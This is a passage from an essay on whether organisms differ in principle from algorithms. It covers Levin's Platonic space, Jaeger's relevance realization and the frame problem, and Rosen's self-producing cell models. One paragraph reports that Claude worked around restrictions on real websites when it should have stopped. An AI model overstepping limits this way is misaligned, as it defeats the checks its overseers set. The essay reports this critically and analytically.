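Bongard and Levin accept that one important difference between evolved and designed systems remains for now. As a tadpole becomes a frog, its cells keep their own chemistry stable, its tissues compete for nutrients and the organs of its face move into place, while the whole animal swims. Engineers rarely build machines whose parts have goals of their own at so many levels. Bongard and Levin expect engineers to start soon, and they predict that sharp boundaries between the two kinds of system will disappear.

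Hanna (2024), in *Organic Systems, Mechanical Systems*, agrees with most of this argument but calls the conclusion a non sequitur. The argument certainly has a gap, because a hard case doesn't erase the difference between clear ones. A person with a brain implant may be hard to classify, but so is dusk, and noon still differs from midnight. We also learn nothing new about a program that sorts three marks from the prospect of lifelike machines.

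Levin largely agrees with critics when they fall back on the narrower claim that the machines people have made so far are nothing like life, though he expects such claims to become outdated quickly. This brings him closer to Jaeger on existing machines, but they still disagree about whether engineers could ever build an agent. That depends on what organisms have that machines lack.

### Patterns from a non-physical space

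Levin asks where a behaviour comes from if the system's rules don't mention it and natural selection didn't favour it. In his preprint *Ingressing Minds* (2025), he proposes that some patterns of form and behaviour come from a non-physical "Platonic space" and enter the physical world through bodies and machines, which act as interfaces. He calls this process ingression. In a short talk, *Platonic Space*, he goes through the argument and says how confident he is in each part.

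1. Once we choose some basic assumptions, mathematical facts such as the value of *e* (about 2.718) are fixed, and nothing we do in the physical world can change them.
2. Some of these facts help explain physical events. Certain cicadas emerge every 13 or 17 years, and the explanation involves prime numbers.
3. So there are facts outside physics that make a difference within it, and physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is false.
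4. The patterns form an ordered space, so that understanding some of them helps us find others.
5. The space may contain patterns that we would recognise as kinds of minds, and simple machines may give access to some of them.

Levin thinks the first two steps are hard to dispute and that the third follows from them. He calls the fourth a metaphysical claim that he can't prove but finds useful because it encourages research. He wants experiments to settle the fifth.

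The third step is less secure than he suggests. A predator that peaks every four years would meet a 12-year cicada at every emergence, but a 13-year cicada only once in 52 years. We can work out by arithmetic which cycle is safer, but the difference has no effect unless predators eat cicadas. *Constraint, Not Ingression* (2026) makes a similar objection, that mathematics is a powerful way of describing things and not a realm with causal force. On this view, the same pattern turns up in different materials because the same constraints apply to them.

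When Levin speaks of causation here, he means that anyone who wants to explain or control the physical system has to take the mathematics into account. He says he doesn't mean the usual sense, in which one event leads to a later one. In the longer talk he adds that if other numbers had been prime, the cicadas would have followed those instead. No experiment can check this, because 13 is necessarily prime.

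Many mathematicians would accept something like the third step, because they believe that numbers exist independently of us. But someone can believe in non-physical numbers without believing in non-physical minds, and the cicada example gives no reason to take that further step. That step also fits badly with Levin's pluralism. If our words only name ways of dealing with a system, then "Platonic space" should also name only a way of dealing with a system. Yet when he says "I think we are the patterns", he is making a claim about what people are.

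Levin defends the ordered space mainly by arguing that the alternative is worse. He says that scientists who call a pattern "emergent" are only reporting their surprise, which leaves them with a catalogue of unconnected facts. Research on tilings suggests that surprising patterns can be studied systematically without assuming such a space. *Surveying Michael Levin's Latent Platonic Spaces* (Chaiken, 2025) describes a theorem about covering a large diamond-shaped board with dominoes. In almost every tiling, the dominoes form regular patterns near the corners and a disordered region in the middle, and the boundary between them is very nearly a circle. Nothing about the shape of a domino suggests a circle, but mathematicians proved that it must appear and went on to study related tilings, without supposing that any pattern enters the board from outside.

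### What kind of space is it?

Chaiken, a retired computer scientist who is sympathetic to Levin, would like the proposal to be more exact. In mathematics, a space consists of points together with a stated structure, such as a distance between them. He describes Levin's spaces as only "kinda mathematical", and suggests using category theory to make them more so. A category is a collection of objects with arrows between them, where following one arrow and then another also counts as an arrow. One category would contain physical objects and another would contain Platonic patterns. A map F, called a functor, would assign a pattern to each object and a change of pattern to each physical change, in such a way that

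F(*f*, then *g*) = F(*f*), then F(*g*).

Suppose *f* is cutting a flatworm and *g* is altering its electrical state. If we knew which change of pattern went with each, we could predict the effect of doing both. But the equation alone is not enough to make a prediction, because it also holds if F gives every object the same pattern and treats every physical change as no change. Levin would have to say what the patterns and arrows are before he looked at the worm. Chaiken calls choosing the arrows the hard part.

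### What would count against the Platonic proposal?

No observation could show that mathematical facts are physical, so any test has to address the later steps. Chaiken reports Levin's claim that the framework led him to discoveries he would not otherwise have made, even if ordinary science could explain them afterwards. This is a good reason for Levin to keep using the framework, but it is weak evidence that the space exists, because false theories can also lead to good experiments.

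Levin's idea of "free compute" is easier to test, at least if it means that a machine gets the results of computations it didn't perform. The teacher's program makes three comparisons, and no program that learns about the marks only by comparing them can always sort three different marks with two. Two yes-or-no answers have only four combinations, but the marks can start in six orders, each of which needs a different rearrangement. If a computer reliably sorted them with two comparisons, the missing information would have to come from something other than those comparisons. Finding no such case in any machine would count against free compute in this strong sense. Keeping Ann ahead of Bob takes no extra steps because the program leaves the pair alone, so it isn't an example of free compute.

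Levin also uses "free" in a weaker sense. If evolution has fixed two angles of a triangle, he says, the third does not have to evolve separately, because the angles add up to 180 degrees. They do on a flat surface, but on a globe, a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way round from each other, has three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees. So the rule an organism can rely on depends on the physical surface it grows on, much as *Constraint, Not Ingression* would lead us to expect.

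His best biological examples are anthrobots, tiny clumps of human windpipe cells that move about on their own. When his group placed them on a scratched layer of nerve cells, the nerve cells grew back across the gap beneath them. Nothing selected these cells for being good anthrobots, but selection for one job can equip cells for another. Windpipe cells have beating hairs that move mucus, and the same hairs can push a loose clump through liquid. The nerve cells' regrowth is harder to explain this way.

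Levin plans to map the features of such constructs to the patterns they express. A fair test would be to use the map to predict how a new construct will behave before anyone builds it, and then check whether that prediction is more accurate than one from ordinary cell biology. If the map repeatedly did no better, there would be little reason to think it described anything beyond the cells.

Such predictions would also answer Nathan Sweet's complaint, in a comment on Segall's post, that nobody had said in advance what would count against the proposal. Sweet argues against a pull towards one ideal form by citing flatworm experiments in which different starting conditions led to different final forms. Levin could reply that the space contains several forms a flatworm may settle into, since his group has made flatworms grow heads shaped like those of other species. Without a list of those forms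 made in advance, the proposal fits one outcome and several equally well.

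## Can an algorithm decide what matters?

Levin expects engineers to build machines with goals of their own, but Jaeger doubts that algorithms could ever give a machine such goals. Jaeger's main reason is that an organism has to work out what matters in a situation before it can solve any problem, and that no algorithm can do this. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) make this argument in detail in *Naturalizing relevance realization*. Relevance realization is their term for picking out what matters before any well-defined problem exists. They think that every organism does this, including bacteria, and that it is the basis of agency.

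### The frame problem

The argument comes from a difficulty that the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, when trying to use formal logic to reason about the effects of actions. Suppose a kitchen robot's program contains the statement that filling the kettle makes it full. The robot cannot deduce from this that the kettle stays the same colour or that the door stays open, so the programmer has to add a statement for everything each action leaves unchanged. With 20 actions and 50 facts to keep track of, that could mean almost 1,000 extra statements.

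Programmers can avoid most of this work with a default rule, the "common-sense law of inertia", by which everything is assumed to stay the same unless there is a reason to think otherwise. The philosopher Seager describes a counterexample by Jerry Fodor, who defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is on. Switching it on turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon. Seager notes that this did not worry AI researchers, since nobody would build a robot that keeps track of fridgeons. But the example shows that the default works only if someone has already chosen sensible properties to track.

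Philosophers then asked more broadly how anyone can ignore countless irrelevant facts without first considering each one. In an example from the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Our Frame Problem*, someone making coffee doesn't consider whether an evil genius has poisoned it. A robot that had to rule out every such possibility by logic would never make the coffee.

One proposed solution to this problem is to use heuristics, which are rules of thumb that usually work. Chow (2013), in *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?*, distinguishes six versions of the problem and argues that the heuristic solutions he examines miss an important part of the problem. Jaeger and colleagues object that we can use a rule of thumb only after recognising what kind of situation we are in, which already requires us to know what matters.

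### The argument step by step

Jaeger and colleagues borrow the terms "small world" and "large world" from the statistician Leonard Savage. Chess is a small world because the starting position, the legal moves and the winning positions are fixed in advance. A leaking ceiling belongs to the large world, where nobody provides a list of permitted moves. The householder might fetch a bucket or ring the landlord. In an example from *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022), the householder plugs the hole with a cork wrapped in a waxed rag and holds it there with duct tape.

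With these terms, we can set out the argument as follows:

1. An algorithm can work only on a well-defined problem, which has a starting state, a goal and a set of permitted steps.
2. Organisms live in a large world, where most problems do not come in this form.
3. An organism must therefore turn an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one before it can solve it by rule.
4. If an algorithm did this, then by step 1, choosing what matters would itself have to be a well-defined problem, with a defined set of features to choose from.
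5. Nobody can define that set in advance, because there is no definite limit to what might matter, relevant features have no property in common, and what matters depends on the situation.
6. Narrowing down the set would require another choice about what matters, which would need its own defined set, and so on without end.
7. Organisms do manage to pick out what matters, so they don't do it by following an algorithm.

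Jaeger and colleagues accept that a computer can imitate parts of this process, but they claim that no formal model can capture all of it. They compare this to Gödel's proof that any sufficiently rich and consistent system of mathematics leaves some truths unproved. In a footnote they add that "computability is not the issue, but formalizability is". Roli and colleagues go further, concluding that "not all organismic behaviors are Turing-computable". This is the first of the three claims distinguished earlier, that some agents do things no Turing machine can compute.

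### Jaeger's three contrasts

Jaeger proposes replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "algorithmic mimicry", and bases this on three differences between organisms and algorithms.

| | Organisms | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | produce and maintain themselves (autopoiesis), so staying alive is their own goal | work towards a target that someone else supplies |
| Embodiment | "software" and "hardware" produce each other | software is separate from hardware |
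| World | large, with mostly ill-defined problems | small, with only well-defined problems |

To illustrate the second contrast, Jaeger points out that a cell uses its genes to make enzymes and needs some of those enzymes to read its genes. A program doesn't build the computer that runs it. Jaeger adds that we can store a program indefinitely and reload it unharmed, while a cell must keep working to stay alive. This difference is less sharp than it sounds, because clinics can store frozen embryos for years.

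The soups of random code described earlier are also a difficult case for the first contrast, because self-replicators took over many of them although no one had given the programs a target. Jaeger could answer that the researchers still designed the programming language, and that copying is not a goal just because it happens. That is reasonable, but it means that lacking an outside target is not enough to make something an agent.

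In the third contrast, Jaeger says that nothing in an algorithm's small world is ever hidden from it. But a poker program has no access to its opponent's cards. Jaeger might reply that the program's world consists only of its inputs, but then an animal's world would consist only of the signals from its senses and would also be small. To distinguish the animal from the program, Jaeger relies on the second contrast and says that an organism makes its own sense organs.

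### Does an exact rule need a well-defined problem?

An algorithm's instructions have to be exact, but they can work on a problem that nobody has defined exactly. *E. coli* roughly follows the rule of tumbling less often when sugar is rising. An engineer could program a small swimming robot with the same rule, give it a sugar sensor and put it in a pond, without describing the pond or defining a set of features that might matter. The robot would ignore passing fish because it has no sensor that detects them. A system can therefore ignore something without first working out that it is irrelevant.

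Jaeger and colleagues would say that the engineer had already solved the problem of relevance by choosing sugar. That is true, but natural selection did the same for the bacterium. They attribute its ability to tell food from poison to trial and error over countless generations, and they describe its responses as evolved habits with very little flexibility. The regress in step 6 stops because the bacterium already has its receptors when it meets the sugar, and a built-in rule stops it in a program in the same way.

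If an inflexible inherited habit counts as relevance realization, a robot with the same habit seems to do it too. If it doesn't, bacteria don't realize relevance, and the claim about all organisms is false. Jaeger and colleagues' best reply is that a bacterium may die if it gets this wrong, whereas nothing is at stake for the robot. They do say that nothing can be relevant to a system for which nothing is good or bad. But this reply concerns whether the goal belongs to the system, and a rule might still be enough to select what matters. The argument is then about the second claim, that a computation can reproduce an agent's behaviour without being an agent.

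People are a harder case because they can realise they have been asking the wrong question. Roli and colleagues describe a puzzle that looks like arithmetic but depends on the shapes of the digits. The solver has to count closed loops, so 8 scores two, 6 scores one, 1 scores none, and 1868 scores five. A program given only the numerical values could not get this from its input, but one given an image of the page could count the loops, since a loop is a patch of background surrounded by ink.

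Jaeger and colleagues anticipate this kind of answer. They say that if a program can choose among several ways of framing a problem, its programmer has just given it one larger frame. But a person also sees the shapes of the digits before thinking of counting the loops in them. If the image is a preset frame for the program, it is hard to see why what the person sees isn't one too.

The regress would stop any process that had to settle what matters before it could settle what matters, whether or not it followed rules. Lewis Carroll published a similar puzzle in 1895, in which a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but demands a further premise that the conclusion follows from them, then another premise about that one, and so on. The usual lesson is that at some point we have to draw the conclusion without adding another premise. Likewise, a processor carries out an instruction without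 needing another to tell it how.

Jaeger and colleagues' alternative does not explain this step either. In their account, an organism's goals, possible actions and affordances (the opportunities and obstacles around it) continually reshape one another. At any moment, the organism "collapses" its set of goals to one, then its set of possible actions to one. Competing strategies, such as exploring and using what it already knows, help determine the result. This is a plausible description of animal behaviour, but it doesn't explain why the organism settles on one goal rather than another, so it doesn't identify a step that an algorithm could not perform. Their main other reason for thinking that an algorithm could not do this is that nobody can say in advance what the options will be.

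### The uses of a screwdriver

The biologist Stuart Kauffman has argued since the 1970s that we cannot list everything an object might be used for. A screwdriver is meant to turn screws, but Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman note that it can also open a can of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. Each use depends on different properties of the screwdriver.

| Use | Properties that matter |
|---|---|
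| Turning a screw | a tip that fits the slot, a handle that is easy to grip |
| Opening a can of paint | a thin tip, a shaft stiff enough to act as a lever |
| Wedging a door | thickness, friction against the floor |
| Scraping putty | a hard, flat edge |

Roli and colleagues point out that we can't deduce one use of an object from another. Someone who knows only that a screwdriver turns screws can't infer that it will hold a door open. They say an algorithm works only by deduction from a fixed set of categories, so it cannot discover new uses. Organisms can, and Roli and colleagues conclude that some of what organisms do is not computable.

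Nobody can write a complete list of uses, but Roli and colleagues say that the uses need not be infinite in number. Every finite set is computable, because some program has all its members stored in a list. A set is computable as long as a suitable program exists, even if nobody ever identifies that program or is able to write it.

If there are infinitely many uses, no finite list can contain them all, but a finite program can generate an unbounded set. A very short program can print every possible string of letters and spaces, starting with the shortest. The phrase "open a can of paint" has 19 characters, so it appears somewhere in the first 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> strings. Any other use that someone could describe in plain English would appear eventually.

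Almost all of this output would be gibberish, so the program would be useless without a way to recognise real uses. Recognising them is the hard part, but Roli and colleagues do not prove that no program could do it. In principle, a program could simulate a screwdriver pressing on the lid of a paint can and check whether the lid comes off. If the physical version of the Church-Turing thesis is true, such a simulation can be as accurate as we like. Someone who thinks it must fail needs an argument from physics, because the length of the list does not affect whether a program can simulate each use.

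Some collections really can't be listed by any program. One example is the collection of all programs that take a positive whole number and always halt with a whole number as the answer. Suppose that someone wrote a program to list all of these and nothing else, and that the list began like this:

| | Answer for 1 | Answer for 2 | Answer for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program | **1** | 2 | 3 |
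| Second program | 2 | **4** | 6 |
| Third program | 1 | 4 | **9** |

We can now write a new program that, for any number n, finds the nth program on the list, runs it on n and adds one to the answer. Its answers begin 2, 5, 10. It always halts, but its answer for 1 differs from the first program's, its answer for 2 differs from the second's, and so on, so it can't be on the list. The list is therefore incomplete, as any such list must be. But everything missing from it is an ordinary program, and we found one by following a simple rule, so the list's incompleteness doesn't show that an algorithm can't find what is missing.

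Jaeger and colleagues could answer that "the uses of a screwdriver" is too vague to define a set, so it makes no sense to ask whether it is computable. This fits their remark that the issue is formalizability. But if the question makes no sense, it doesn't follow that organisms do something uncomputable. A person with a stuck lid also doesn't need the complete list, only one use that works.

### Finding a new use

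Roli and colleagues also describe a robot that has to crack coconuts. Its only tool is an engine block used as a paperweight. The robot can't deduce from this that the block will crack a coconut. They accept that it could if its program stated that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. But then, they say, the use was already in the program and the robot has not discovered anything.

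A conclusion can follow from a program's premises without anyone having put it there. The highway that Langton's ant builds follows from its two rules, but Langton didn't write a highway into them. Likewise, if a program needs a long chain of reasoning to find a use for an object, that use could be new to everyone, including the programmer. If we refuse to call this a discovery because the premises were already there, then people never discover uses either, since a screwdriver was already stiff and thin before anyone opened a can with it.

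Roli and colleagues make a better point about what a program leaves out. They compare its possibilities to the huge number of ways a set of Lego bricks can fit together. Sticky tape and a knife add possibilities that the rules for joining bricks don't cover. A program that represents only whole bricks can't work out what half a brick would do. One that represents shapes and materials could, although it would leave out something else, as every model does. But the senses and memory of every animal leave things out too.

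They also argue that the robot could not tell whether it was making progress. Suppose that cracking the coconut takes six steps, with 20 options at each, and that the robot gets no feedback until the coconut breaks. It would have 64 million sequences to try, which is impractical with real coconuts but not uncomputable. An animal with the same options and no other information would do no better. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, makes a similar distinction about a book by Landgrebe and Smith, which argues that AI can never match human intelligence. He replies that they show only that matching it is impossible in practice, using current mathematics, and not that it is logically impossible.

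Animals usually have other information. They inherit some expectations and learn others, so they don't try most of the useless sequences. Machine learning can narrow a program's search in a similar way. Roli and colleagues reply that the designers still choose what the program learns to optimise, so the dispute is again about where goals come from.

Roli and colleagues also claim that the outputs of an algorithmic system depend entirely on its inputs, with no contribution from its own history. A post on the forum LessWrong, *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, replies that a large language model has plenty of history, both in the numbers adjusted during its training and in the text it has already processed. This reply is correct if the claim is only about memory, but Roli and colleagues probably mean something stronger, since they are interested in how an organism's past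 activity built the organism itself.

### Can predictive processing explain relevance?

In 2022 Andersen, Miller and Vervaeke proposed a mechanism for relevance realization. It draws on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when a prediction is wrong. According to the introduction to an interview with Vervaeke in Petersonsphere's *Exploring the Mind*, they think that our ability to ignore the right things depends on trade-offs in precision weighting. Precision is a measure of how reliable a signal is expected to be. In the simplest case, the brain would revise an estimate like this:

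new estimate = prediction + k × (observation − prediction),

where k is the precision of the observation divided by the combined precision of the observation and the prediction.

Suppose a driver expects the car in front to be 20 metres away, but it looks 30 metres away. On a clear day, the view might be nine times as precise as the prediction, so k is 0.9 and the new estimate is 29 metres. In fog, the view might be only a quarter as precise as the prediction, so k is 0.2 and the new estimate is 22 metres. The view counts for much less in fog, and the driver doesn't have to go through a list of things to ignore. But the brain must also estimate the precisions, which involves trade-offs, for example between focusing on one source of information and spreading attention across many.

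A computer can do this arithmetic. Vervaeke helped to develop this account, although he, Jaeger and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can fully capture relevance realization. They don't reject the predictive account, and say they want to give it a basis in biology, but they make two criticisms of it. The first is that it doesn't explain how an organism came to monitor some channels of information and not others. Evolution can explain this for the bacterium's receptors, and designers or earlier training can explain it for a machine. The second is that the account assumes an organism's beliefs will eventually become accurate whatever they were at first, although the world may change too quickly for that. This is a good criticism of one method of learning, but it doesn't show that every algorithm must fail.

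Another limitation of precision is that a signal can be reliable without being relevant. The driver may see the colour of the car in front very clearly, but colour has no bearing on when to brake. To explain why distance matters more, we have to mention the driver's goal of avoiding a crash. *Framing the predictive mind* discusses several possible replies to the frame problem, including the view that relevance simply is precision weighting.

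Researchers disagree about how much the predictive approach has achieved. In a talk transcribed as Petersonsphere's *The Crossroads of Predictive Processing and Relevance Realization*, Vervaeke says that the two frameworks are converging on a solution to the frame problem. *What active inference still can't do* (2025) concludes that neither active inference, the branch of the theory that also covers action, nor any other framework in cognitive science has solved the problem of relevance. If that is right, the failure of computational theories so far is not evidence that relevance realization is uncomputable, because their rivals have failed too.

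### Could a robot have its own reasons?

In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) observe that engineers have struggled to build artificial agents that respond to what is relevant in context. They think such an agent would have to be the source of its own values and goals. Unlike Jaeger, they allow that an artificial system could meet this condition. A robot that makes its own body would be very hard to build, so they consider robots with self-sustaining habits instead. A habit is self-sustaining if the processes that produce it depend on its being repeated. Such a robot could assess situations by whether they help keep its habits going.

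They suggest modelling such robots with Friston's free energy principle, but they recognise that the principle also applies to very simple things. When two pendulums hang from the same beam and come to swing together, we can describe each as inferring the other's motion, but neither can select what to do next. Kiverstein and colleagues distinguish the pendulums from systems that choose actions according to their expected results, such as a simulated bacterium that learned to move along a chemical gradient. Critics object that the mathematics works only when a system and its surroundings influence each other symmetrically, whereas an agent actively regulates the relationship. They also object that an organism's history shapes what it does, while a system that returns to its steady state loses all trace of its past. Kiverstein and colleagues reply to the objection about history that systems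 which choose actions in this way tend never to settle into a single state, and so can learn from their past. They add that, as far as they know, nobody has yet built formal models of this. They conclude only that it is too soon to call the free energy principle incompatible with their view of agency.

One of their examples, smoking, is a problem for Jaeger. Smoking can sustain itself as a habit even though it harms the smoker, so things can matter to an agent without helping it survive. Jaeger and colleagues could answer that only living things can form habits that matter to them. But they would need a separate argument for this, because it does not follow from the regress or from the fact that uses cannot all be listed.

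An online review of Jaeger and colleagues' paper, also titled *Naturalizing relevance realization*, suggests that unconventional computing might solve the problem of relevance. This may concede too much, because Jaeger and colleagues have not shown that conventional computing cannot solve it. *Realize What Matters* (2026) already takes computational principles from their theory for organising large amounts of information. Jaeger could accept such a tool as useful mimicry.

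### What current AI systems show

In *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (Brain Inspired podcast, 2026), Jaeger described the ability to judge which problems are worth solving as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI. Recent AI results in mathematics do not test this directly, because the problems were already well-defined. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reported that an AI system had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reported that an OpenAI model had disproved a major conjecture in topology. Jaeger had already listed long proofs among the tasks at which algorithms do better than people. The results are more damaging to Roli and colleagues' claim that mathematical discovery depends on insights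 that are not algorithmic, because either these results needed no such insight or an algorithm can provide it.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which the company's model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. These cases count against the idea that an algorithm can exploit only the opportunities its designers foresaw. They don't show that Claude had goals of its own, since working around a restriction can serve an assigned task. The workarounds also show poor judgement about what mattered, because the restrictions were important.

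The best evidence for Jaeger comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts on 60 percent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. Random guessing would typically score within about five points of 50 percent, so 60 percent is only weak evidence of any skill. Sarah Wang (2026) repeated the test with three newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

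Evidence like this can test claims about performance. The claim that algorithms never find unforeseen options looks false. The claim that they judge open-ended research worse than people holds for the models tested, but a better model could overturn it. Neither result bears on whether relevance realization is uncomputable, because the failure of some programs does not show that every program would fail. Test scores also don't show whether anything matters to the system being tested, so even if a model agreed with the experts on all 92 pairs, Jaeger could still call the agreement mimicry.

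## Is a self-producing system beyond computation?

Jaeger's charge of mimicry rests on the idea that organisms have goals of their own because they have to keep making themselves. Robert Rosen went further and argued from self-production that any system organised like a living cell must have models that no Turing machine can simulate. His description of the cell has held up well, but critics have found a serious gap in his proof.

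### Why a cell has something at stake

In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word "autopoiesis" for the way a living cell keeps making itself. A bacterium, unlike a car factory, produces its own parts. Its enzymes (proteins that speed up particular chemical reactions) help turn nutrients into more enzymes and into the fatty molecules of the cell's membrane, which keeps the enzymes close enough together to work. The enzymes and membrane break down over time, so the cell lasts only as long as it keeps replacing them.

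*Every body's gotta eat* (Nave, 2022) compares a bacterium with the control centre of Britain's electricity grid to explain why this might matter for agency. The centre monitors millions of sensors, forecasts demand and calls on reserves to keep the supply steady. It also runs on electricity, so in a weak sense it depends on its own success. But if the power fails, its chips and wires stay intact, and it can carry on once the supply returns. A starved bacterium loses the enzymes and membrane it would need to start again. Nave argues that only a system like the bacterium can have its own existence as the goal of what it does.

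A snowman also ceases to exist in the wrong conditions, but nobody thinks it has goals. On Nave's account, the bacterium differs because its own activity keeps it in existence, while a snowman does nothing to stay frozen.

None of this rules out modelling a cell on a computer. Chu and Ho (2006) point out in *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life* that Maturana and Varela illustrated autopoiesis with their own computer model. In that model, which they published with Ricardo Uribe in 1974, a catalyst on a grid turns nearby particles into links. The links join to form a wall around the catalyst, and new links replace those that decay.

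### Rosen's three maps

Cornish-Bowden and Cárdenas explain that autopoiesis emphasizes physical structure and the membrane, whereas Rosen was more interested in the logic of which components produce which. From 1958 he developed the metabolism-repair system, or (M,R)-system, a model that treats each process in a cell as a mathematical map from inputs to outputs.

The first map, f, represents the whole metabolism. It turns nutrients from a set A into products in a set B. But the enzymes that carry out f wear out, so the cell needs a second process, Φ, which uses the products to make f again. Rosen called this "repair", although it is actually replacement. The machinery for Φ wears out too, so something must make Φ, something else must make that, and so on without end.

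To stop this regress, Rosen added one more map, β, which he called "replication", though it has nothing to do with reproduction. M is the set of possible metabolisms, and S is the set of possible repair maps.

| Map | From | To | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metabolism, f | A | B | f(a) = b |
| Repair, Φ | B | M | Φ(b) = f |
| Replication, β | M | S | β(f) = Φ |

Something must also make β. Rosen's answer was that the product b can serve as β. Any b defines an "evaluation map", which takes each possible repair map Φ to Φ(b), the metabolism that Φ would make from b. If no two repair maps make the same metabolism from b, the evaluation map has an inverse, which takes a metabolism to the only repair map that could have made it from b. This inverse is β. Since b determines β, and the metabolism already produces b, the cell needs nothing else to make β.

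Rosen described the result in terms taken from Aristotle. If f turns a into b, then a is the material cause of b, and f, which does the making, is the efficient cause. A system is closed to efficient causation if it produces all of its own efficient causes. It can still take in nutrients and energy from outside.

### An example with 12 numbers

Rosen never gave a concrete example of such a system. Letelier, Soto-Andrade and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational invariance and metabolic closure*, supplied one using the numbers 0 to 11, with arithmetic as on a clock face, so that only the remainder after dividing by 12 counts. A and B both consist of these 12 numbers. The only metabolisms allowed are multiplications by a fixed number c, and each repair map has a number k:

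f<sub>c</sub>(a) = c × a

Φ<sub>k</sub>(b) = f<sub>k×b</sub>

For the metabolism f<sub>7</sub> and the nutrient 5, the product is 7 × 5 = 35, which leaves a remainder of 11. The repair map has to make f<sub>7</sub> from 11, so we need a k for which 11 × k leaves a remainder of 7. Only k = 5 works, since 11 × 5 = 55 = 48 + 7. Other choices of metabolism and nutrient turn out differently.

| Nutrient a | Metabolism | Product b | What k must satisfy | Values of k that work |
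|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | f<sub>7</sub> | 11 | 11k = 7 | 5 |
| 5 | f<sub>2</sub> | 10 | 10k = 2 | 5, 11 |
| 5 | f<sub>3</sub> | 3 | 3k = 3 | 1, 5, 9 |
| 4 | f<sub>5</sub> | 8 | 8k = 5 | none |

When b is 8, no repair map can remake f<sub>5</sub>. When b is 10 or 3, several repair maps would work, so the metabolism doesn't determine which one to make. The inversion succeeds only when b is 1, 5, 7 or 11, the numbers that share no factor with 12 other than 1. For b = 11, the replication map is β(f<sub>c</sub>) = Φ<sub>11c</sub>. With c = 7, the index is 11 × 7 = 77, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 12, as before.

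The inversion also requires us to rule out nearly all conceivable metabolisms. The example allows just 12 of the almost nine trillion ways to assign an output to each of 12 inputs. A system with two nutrients and two products shows why we cannot allow them all. It would have four possible metabolisms and 16 possible repair maps, so for any b, four different repair maps would make each metabolism. Letelier and colleagues conclude that Rosen's formulation, which sometimes seems to allow every map, cannot be right.

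Real cells may not meet this requirement. Letelier and colleagues also examined a miniature metabolism in which molecules s, t and u combine in three reactions to form st, su and stu. Each reaction needs one of these products as its catalyst, so there are 27 ways to assign the catalysts. They excluded any in which a molecule catalyses a reaction that makes it or uses it up, and one more in which stu catalysed nothing, leaving three. The network can therefore make all its own catalysts, but its metabolism doesn't determine a unique repair map, so β does not exist.

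The 12-number system has a β, and anyone can work out everything it does with pencil and paper. So the inversion alone does not make a system uncomputable. Rosen's argument that such systems are uncomputable needs further assumptions about machines.

### From closure to uncomputability

Rosen gave his best-known version of the proof in his 1991 book *Life Itself*. In Chu and Ho's reconstruction, it goes roughly as follows:

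1. Suppose that a system closed to efficient causation is a "mechanism", meaning that a finite set of state variables describes it completely. Rosen counts every Turing machine as a mechanism.
2. We can then divide the system into parts and recover the whole by putting them together again. Each function belongs to a part of its own.
3. In the diagram that Rosen uses here, f has two functions. It makes B from A, and it also makes Φ from B. It must therefore consist of two parts.
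4. Φ now has to make both parts of f. That gives it two functions as well, so it must also consist of two parts.
5. Something has to make each part of Φ, which means dividing f again, and the division never ends.
6. No finite description is possible, so the system is not a mechanism, and it has models that no Turing machine can simulate.

Chu and Ho reject what they call the localization hypothesis, the assumption that each function belongs to its own part. The hypothesis fails even for familiar machines. A car's engine turns the wheels and drives the alternator that charges the battery, but no one could divide it into one part for driving and another for charging.

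Their own example uses a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life. One grid has two regions of equal size, with a working Turing machine in the left region and nothing in the right. A second grid is the same except that the machine is on the right. A cell on the left may be dead in both grids, but it is part of a machine in the first and part of an empty space in the second, so what it contributes depends on the cells around it. If ordinary machines also violate the localization hypothesis, then the fact that organisms violate it does not show that they aren't machines.

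The mathematical biologist A. H. Louie, a former student of Rosen's, declared this criticism "null and void" in 2007. Chu and Ho (2007), in *The Localization Hypothesis and Machines*, report and answer his three objections:

- **Rosen's result is a proven theorem, so any counterexample must be mistaken.** Chu and Ho reply that a correct counterexample would show that the proof was wrong. They add that they had not offered one, since they had only examined Rosen's own simplest model of a machine.
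- **They misdefined "mechanism".** Rosen held that in every mechanism, taking the system apart is the reverse of putting it together. Chu and Ho had also assumed that every system with this property is a mechanism. They reply that their argument never uses the extra assumption, and their chain of steps bears this out.
- **They drew the closed system incorrectly.** They reply that their diagram matches one in Rosen's book, and that its details play no part in the argument.

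None of these objections defends the localization hypothesis, so the gap remains.

In *Computational Realizations of Living Systems*, Chu and Ho (2007) also attack, more formally, the assumption that taking a mechanism apart reverses putting it together. They prove that this is never true in general for a finite system with more than three states. The king and queen of hearts and the king and queen of spades illustrate the difficulty. Colour and rank together identify every card, so we can analyse the set into those two descriptions. But we cannot build the set from one group of cards that differ only in colour and another that differ only in rank. If the kings form the first group, the two remaining queens differ in colour, not rank. Chu and Ho conclude that Rosen's theorem might still be true but nobody has proved it.

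### Writing the loop as a program

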